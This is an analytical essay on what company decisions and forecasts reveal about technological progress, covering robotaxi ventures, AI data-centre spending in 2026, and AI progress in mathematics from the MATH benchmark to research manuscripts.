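Ford announced the closure of Argo AI in October 2022. It reduced the stated value of its investment by $2.7 billion, according to IoT World Today's *Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed*. Fortune (2022) quotes chief executive Jim Farley as saying that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Ford's finance chief put mass deployment "five-plus years away", according to Stopford in CarExpert. Volkswagen, Argo's other main backer, also left, and Fortune's sources say it did so because of Ford's decision, so the two exits count as one piece of evidence.

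In May 2024, nineteen months after the closure, Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It would therefore have been wrong to take the closure as a sign that driverless taxis were far away. Farley had made a narrower claim about profit and scale, and had also said that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. A company that expects to buy a technology later can stop developing it without doubting that it will work.

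GM bought Cruise in 2016 and put more than $10 billion into it, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). At its height, Cruise was running robotaxis in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, so GM did get a partly working technology. Cruise then paused its ride service. For over a year, GM's executives kept saying that the robotaxis would return soon and that GM was still committed to Cruise, according to Fortune (Mathews, 2024). On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis.

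The executives' reassurances were almost useless as evidence, because a company about to give up has much the same reason to reassure its staff and investors as one that plans to continue. Even when it announced the withdrawal, GM (2024) called itself "fully committed to autonomous driving", by which it now meant automated features for privately owned cars.

GM gave two reasons for stopping: the time and money needed to expand the robotaxi business, and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The $10 billion it had already spent should not have affected the decision, because GM couldn't get it back either way.

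Competition can drive a company out of a field in which the technology is doing well. Suppose GM needed another $5 billion to compete for a business worth $50 billion. A chance of success above 10% would justify the cost. If a rival's lead then reduced what GM could win to $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. According to Silicon UK, Waymo was growing and had announced its expansion to Miami a week before GM's decision. Waymo's success may partly explain a decision that looked from outside like bad news about robotaxis.

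Ford, GM and Uber all gave up developing their own driverless taxis, but the company with the best results kept expanding. Someone who judged the technology by what most companies did would have concluded that it was failing.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. That is ten times the figure for May 2024. Data from a state regulator also point to a large service, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive are without a passenger, though, so a large number of rides doesn't necessarily mean a profit, and Farley could still be right about that.

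Waymo has also decided to stop offering its rides through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. An Uber customer there gets a human driver if no Waymo is nearby. Without that backup, Waymo will lose customers if it has too few cars, so the decision suggests it is confident that it can deploy enough. But Waymo also gains direct control over its relationship with customers, and it has more than a year to reverse the decision.

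Waymo's freeway service has been less successful. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It still operates on city streets.

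These pauses are more informative about the technology than Ford's and GM's exits were, because they show a situation the cars can't handle reliably. Waymo had also stopped service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. No car can yet make every trip a human driver could, but Underwood's panel didn't expect one to until 2030.

| Decision | What it suggested | What happened |
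|---|---|---|
| Ford names a date, 2016 | driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | false alarm |
| Ford backs Argo AI, 2017 | Level 4 cars by 2021 | false alarm |
| GM funds Cruise, 2016–2024 | a large robotaxi business for GM | robotaxis in several cities, but no lasting business |
| Ford closes Argo AI, 2022 | profitable robotaxis are far away | Waymo grew quickly, but its profitability is unclear |
| GM stops funding Cruise, 2024 | GM can't compete at a reasonable cost | Waymo kept growing |
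| Waymo expands, 2024–2026 | its cars can handle city streets | tracked capability |
| Waymo pauses freeway rides, May 2026 | its cars can't handle construction zones reliably | tracked capability, and the problem returned after a fix |

The decisions that tracked the capability of self-driving cars came from the company operating them, and mostly reflected what its cars could already do. They would not have helped someone making a forecast in 2017, when Ford, GM and Alphabet were all investing and outsiders couldn't tell from the money which of them would succeed.

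### The data centre bets of 2026

Companies are now spending far more on data centres than carmakers ever spent on driverless cars. The spring plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft came to about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares their plans over the year:

| Plans for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
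|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

If all $730 billion of this spending goes into AI equipment that lasts five years, and the companies want a return of 10% a year, the equipment has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, or about $184 billion a year, before costs. The four companies must therefore expect customers to buy much more computing than they do now, or think the chance of that is high enough to justify the spending. Machines able to do every human task would be enormously profitable, so a small chance that they will arrive soon could also justify some of the spending, but we can't tell how much.

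Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which has nothing to do with how close any milestone is.

Investors also risk their own money, and they reacted badly to the companies' third-quarter results. The combined market value of the four fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report that relays the Financial Times. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Google's share price may also have fallen because its search business was slowing. Still, the managers' spending and the investors' selling were both costly decisions, and they support different conclusions.

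Managers can have reasons to spend that don't depend on what they know about AI. If companies fear losing customers to rivals, one company's larger budget can push the others to raise theirs, even if none of them has learned anything new. Four companies' budgets are then much weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. Ford may have been responding to similar pressure when it promised a driverless car for the same year as BMW, though the two companies could also have chosen the date independently.

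Companies that need to raise money also have a motive to persuade investors that large returns are close, especially if they depend heavily on outside money. Alphabet planned to sell securities worth $85 billion, and Meta announced plans to issue $95 billion. This motive is a reason to discount a company's public forecasts, though lenders and shareholders may demand evidence that the public doesn't see.

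### Targets, admissions and restrictions

OpenAI set a target of building an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met the target by its own measurements. A company's target can be more accurate than an outsider's forecast because the company can direct staff and computing power towards it. But OpenAI chose and defined this milestone, and also judged whether it had been reached. Outsiders can't check the result as easily as they could have checked whether Ford's car had a steering wheel. That autumn, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so people could reasonably disagree about whether they amount to a competent intern.

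A company's admission of slow progress is usually more credible than a promise, because the company has less to gain from it. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Yet Meta's spending plan for the year was higher that month than in January, and in October the company raised the lower end again. The spending can be consistent with his remark, since a data centre runs for many years and may still be fully used if agents arrive a year late. Meta may also fear falling behind its rivals. But anyone who followed only the budget would have thought Meta was becoming more optimistic about agents.

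Security measures can also reveal information before a company publishes it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. Outsiders learned about this possible capability almost four weeks before the release began.

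The restrictions slowed OpenAI's own work, so the company did more than announce a concern. But a precaution can be justified even when the danger is unlikely. If it costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, a 1% chance of that damage is enough. OpenAI might also have welcomed the publicity, because a warning that a model may be dangerous also advertises how capable it is. The concern proved justified by OpenAI's own standard when the company classified Astra as critical on 1 September. To judge how much weight the next such warning deserves, we would also need to count the precautions that companies took over capabilities their models turned out not to have.

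## Mathematics from 2021 to 2026: the signals compared on one subject

Between 2021 and 2026, AI went from failing high-school competition problems to writing research manuscripts in mathematics. People made dated forecasts at almost every stage, so we can compare a survey, a paid contest, a tournament and several technical papers on one subject, some of them from the same few months.

### The MATH benchmark

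*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Each has one final answer, such as 2/3, which software can check. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. One who dislikes mathematics got 8 right (40%), and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%). The language models of the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems.

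Larger models were solving most other text benchmarks, but size hardly helped on this benchmark. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% if this trend continued. Making GPT-2 15 times larger added 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase, so the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had about 10^11 parameters. They concluded that building larger models was an impractical way to solve the benchmark and that progress would probably require new algorithms.

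Two other results in the same paper suggested a quicker route. First, after training on a large set of extra exercises, the smallest GPT-2 did about as well as a model 130 times its size. Second, models that wrote out a solution before answering did worse than models that answered at once, although training on human solutions helped. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed closing this gap as a direction for research. A reader who wanted to know when scores would rise could therefore watch for the first model that did better when it wrote out its working.

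### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's developers, opened a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that their combined forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%, while the actual best score was 50.3%, from Google's model Minerva. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even that soon.

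Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a prediction without that limit. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, wrote in a comment that he probably would have been wrong even with a wider range.

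Timing made the one-year error look larger. Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the exact date the contest's forecast was for. According to Google's paper, the best published score before it was 6.9%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost twice the true value, and people would have called the forecasters too optimistic. A day's difference can't explain the error in the 2025 forecast, because AI reached the predicted level three years early.

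Another commenter suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed over time. The best score on one of them, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. When only a few models have attempted a benchmark, a low score may reflect how little anyone has tried. The commenter thought that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted this was hindsight.

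### What Minerva changed

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how Google built Minerva. They took PaLM, a general language model, and continued its training on scientific papers and on web pages that contained formulas, preserving the mathematical notation. They showed the model four worked examples so it would write out its steps. They then had it solve each problem many times, 64 times for the largest version, and took the most common answer. This works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

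| Parameters | General training only (PaLM) | With mathematical training (Minerva) | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The GPT-2 trend would give about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone wouldn't solve the benchmark. But a model with 62 billion parameters, about a third of the size of GPT-3, passed 40% with mathematical training and voting. The figure of 10^35 was based on the assumption that only size would change.

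Earlier papers had pointed to most of these changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues cite work on "scratchpads" from 2021 and on "chain of thought" from 2022, both of which got models to solve new problems by writing out their steps. They took majority voting from another 2022 paper. The contest had closed in September 2021, so its forecasters couldn't have read the 2022 papers. Someone forecasting in the spring of 2022 could have read them and seen that the gap named in the MATH paper was closing. Some progress had also gone unmeasured. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available to the public, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

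Google's spending gave outsiders little extra warning. Further training a 540-billion-parameter model is expensive, but the public learned the details from the paper that announced the result. OpenAI's researchers had been publishing on automated theorem proving since 2020, so outsiders could tell that the company was interested, but not when to expect a result.

### Three forecasts from 2022

Steinhardt made a new forecast for MATH on 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that the score a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his prediction, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. He had clearly learned from the surprise, but a benchmark is also easier to forecast when its best score is 50% and people know which methods work.

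Others reacted much less when the question was about the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems that require full proofs. About one contestant in twelve wins gold. A reader of Steinhardt's first report was surprised that Metaculus's forecast date for an AI gold medal had hardly moved after Minerva came out.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared experts with superforecasters, asked about the same medal. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts in teams over four months. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and well-argued reasons. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, four months after Minerva. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy review, the AI experts had given an 8.6% chance of the gold-level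 result that AI achieved in July 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. For the eventual MATH result, the figures were 21.4% and 9.3%.

One miss is weak evidence about the experts' calibration, and their figure probably comes from very few people. Only five to nine AI specialists answered each of the tournament's main questions about advanced AI. There were more superforecasters, but their answers were not always consistent. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and a 3.8% chance that this would happen before 2070.

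AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was open from 12 June to 3 August that year, so some people answered before Minerva and some after. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by 2027. If the chance is the same in each of the five years, that implies a 34% chance within three years. This is four times the tournament experts' figure for Olympiad gold, although matching the best Putnam entrants is probably harder.

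Researchers who answered a short questionnaire seem to have done better than superforecasters who had months to think and money at stake. This may have been partly luck. The median respondent also gave five years for folding laundry and for telephone banking, which fits the habit of predicting that hard problems will take some familiar number of years.

### The steps to Olympiad gold

Minerva was still far from an Olympiad medal. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted a solution as correct if the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning, whereas Olympiad judges read the whole proof. Majority voting also doesn't help much with proofs, because two correct proofs can look completely different.

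Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, could write proofs, but only in geometry, which usually supplies one or two of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024 and was the first system to surpass an average gold medallist on them. On Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, several commenters on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pointed out that this result covered only geometry. One asked whether a medal should count if somebody has to translate the problems for the system first.

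In July 2024, DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry 2 with a new system called AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together they scored 28 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, one point short of gold. They solved neither combinatorics problem. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

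That September, OpenAI released o1, which works in ordinary language, and a trader on Manifold remarked that competition mathematics no longer seemed to need a specially trained model. This suggested that the translation step could be avoided. Still, no AI had reached a gold-level score when Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* shortly before the July 2025 Olympiad.

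Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level that month. DeepMind described its result as official in an announcement that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) cites. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and solved five of the six problems. Research was a bigger gap than the unsolved sixth problem. Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that somebody already knows, while a researcher often doesn't know whether a solution exists.

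### How far should the near miss have moved a forecast?

Suppose someone in July 2024 wanted to update the tournament's forecasts to account for AlphaProof's result. They would multiply the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. The experts' prior odds are 0.086 / 0.914, or about 0.094. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

| Starting forecast | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
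|---|---|---|
| Experts, 8.6% | 32% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 11% | 32% |

The ratio is a judgement, since nobody has a list of comparable near misses from which to calculate it. If a result like AlphaProof's had a 50% chance of occurring if gold was coming by the end of 2025 and a 10% chance if it wasn't, the ratio would be 5. Lowering the 10% to 2.5% would make it 20. The result was only one point short of gold and DeepMind had a year to improve its systems, which are both reasons for a high ratio. The two unsolved combinatorics problems are a reason for a lower one, because the systems might have lacked something that more training wouldn't supply. The systems also failed to win gold in 2024, which used up one of the remaining chances.

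The starting forecast matters as much as the ratio. To reach an even chance, the experts would have needed a ratio of about 11 and the superforecasters one of about 42. Both forecasts were also 21 months old by then, so a proper update would first have included the other evidence since October 2022, such as AlphaGeometry.

Forecasting platforms show roughly how strongly people reacted. On Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a rise of 20 percentage points next to a leaked report of the result and 30 points next to DeepMind's announcement. We don't know the price before the leak, but we can calculate the smallest likelihood ratio each rise implies. A 30-point rise requires the least evidence when it goes from 35% to 65%, which takes a ratio of about 3.4. If the two rises were separate and added up to 50 points, the ratio was at least 9. The traders' reaction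 therefore fits the assumed range of 5 to 20, though the true ratio could have been higher.

A later, undated copy of the market, which already links to OpenAI's announcement of o1, shows a 45% chance of gold by the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus had similar expectations in early 2025, although the questions there were stricter. The median forecast of 284 people for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. The median for *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, but only 15 people had answered.

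These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, and most of the improvement must have come from evidence that appeared after 2022. But the forecast chance of gold in 2025 was still roughly even, less than a year after a system had missed gold by one point.

### The Putnam competition

The 2016 survey asked when AI would perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition. The median answer was 2051, according to Alexander, and six years later it was 2027. A second question was about theorems that top journals would publish:

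| Round and method | Putnam | Publishable theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, median answer | 2051 | 2066 |
| 2016, fitted curves | about 2050 | about 2059 |
| 2022, median answer | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2023, fitted curves | not reported here | about 2045 |

The fitted curves for 2016 come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Its supplement shows that only 45 people answered the Putnam question and 31 the one about theorems, so a few different respondents could have moved either date by years. The 2045 date for theorems comes from Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 round. Because the method is different, the later date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more cautious since 2022.

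AI was nearing the Putnam milestone by the autumn of 2025. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) describes 96 new problems in the style of the competition, prepared in cooperation with Google DeepMind. The best models, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored high on these but lower on the real problems from 2024. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90. That is the company's own figure, and the problems had been public for almost a year.

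If DeepSeek's result counts, AI reached the milestone about a year before the date the 2022 respondents gave and 25 years before the date the 2016 respondents gave. Even if it doesn't count, the Olympiad results make a date far beyond 2027 hard to defend. The Putnam date moved 24 years between the two rounds, almost all of it in the right direction. The earlier date was close to useless, though the researchers probably had good reasons to change their minds, since language models had improved enormously.

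### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard problems whose answers software can check. About a quarter are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. A month after the benchmark's release, the best score rose from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its model o3.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows how this affected the AI Digest survey. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the result at the end of 2025, while the median from those who answered after it was about 10% too high. The announcement therefore improved the forecasts, though people overreacted slightly. The article's author overreacted more than most. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and the result was 40.7%. He had reasoned that a model able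 to do most graduate-level problems would score about 75%, but the difficulty levels poorly predicted which problems AI could solve. OpenAI had also measured o3's score itself, and Epoch AI later measured 18.7%.

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose much faster. The best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early failures were therefore probably due to faulty problems, but errors can't explain most of the change. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible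 to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the rest.

A nearly perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't show that AI can do research. Somebody chose each problem and already knew its answer, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument without being able to prove it.

### Theorems for top journals

The survey's question about theorems requires much more. AI has to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously", and it has to come up with the theorems itself. A system that solves one famous problem under close supervision would not qualify.

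*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) explains why claims about research are hard to compare. It states a general conjecture, that AI tools will soon accomplish some research tasks in some fields, without specifying the expense, the amount of human supervision, the success rate or the quality of the results. People who disagree about whether AI can do mathematical research may just be making different assumptions about these four things. The survey question specifies the supervision and the quality fairly well, but "routinely" specifies the success rate only roughly, and the question doesn't mention expense.

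On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cautiously describes them as "claiming advances" across a wide range of fields. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

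A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is correct, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read it line by line, which takes far longer than generating it. A formal proof also doesn't show whether the result is good enough for a top journal. Klainerman argues that the creative core of mathematics is conceptual discovery and understanding, and editors look for some of that too.

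The number 722 doesn't show that the model does this routinely, because that depends on how many attempts failed. It is also unclear how independently the model worked. The Next Web reports that one prominent result, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects, did not follow the standard procedure. OpenAI risked some of its reputation by publishing so much that others can check, but a few mistakes among hundreds of manuscripts would embarrass it less than a mistake in a single famous proof.

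So it isn't yet clear whether AI has reached the theorem milestone. If experts accept that the model proposed and proved many results of the required quality with little help, AI reached it in 2026, 40 years before the median date from 2016 and 11 years before the 2022 median of 2037. If they find that people chose the problems, or that few of the results belong in a top journal, the milestone is still ahead and could come before or after 2037.
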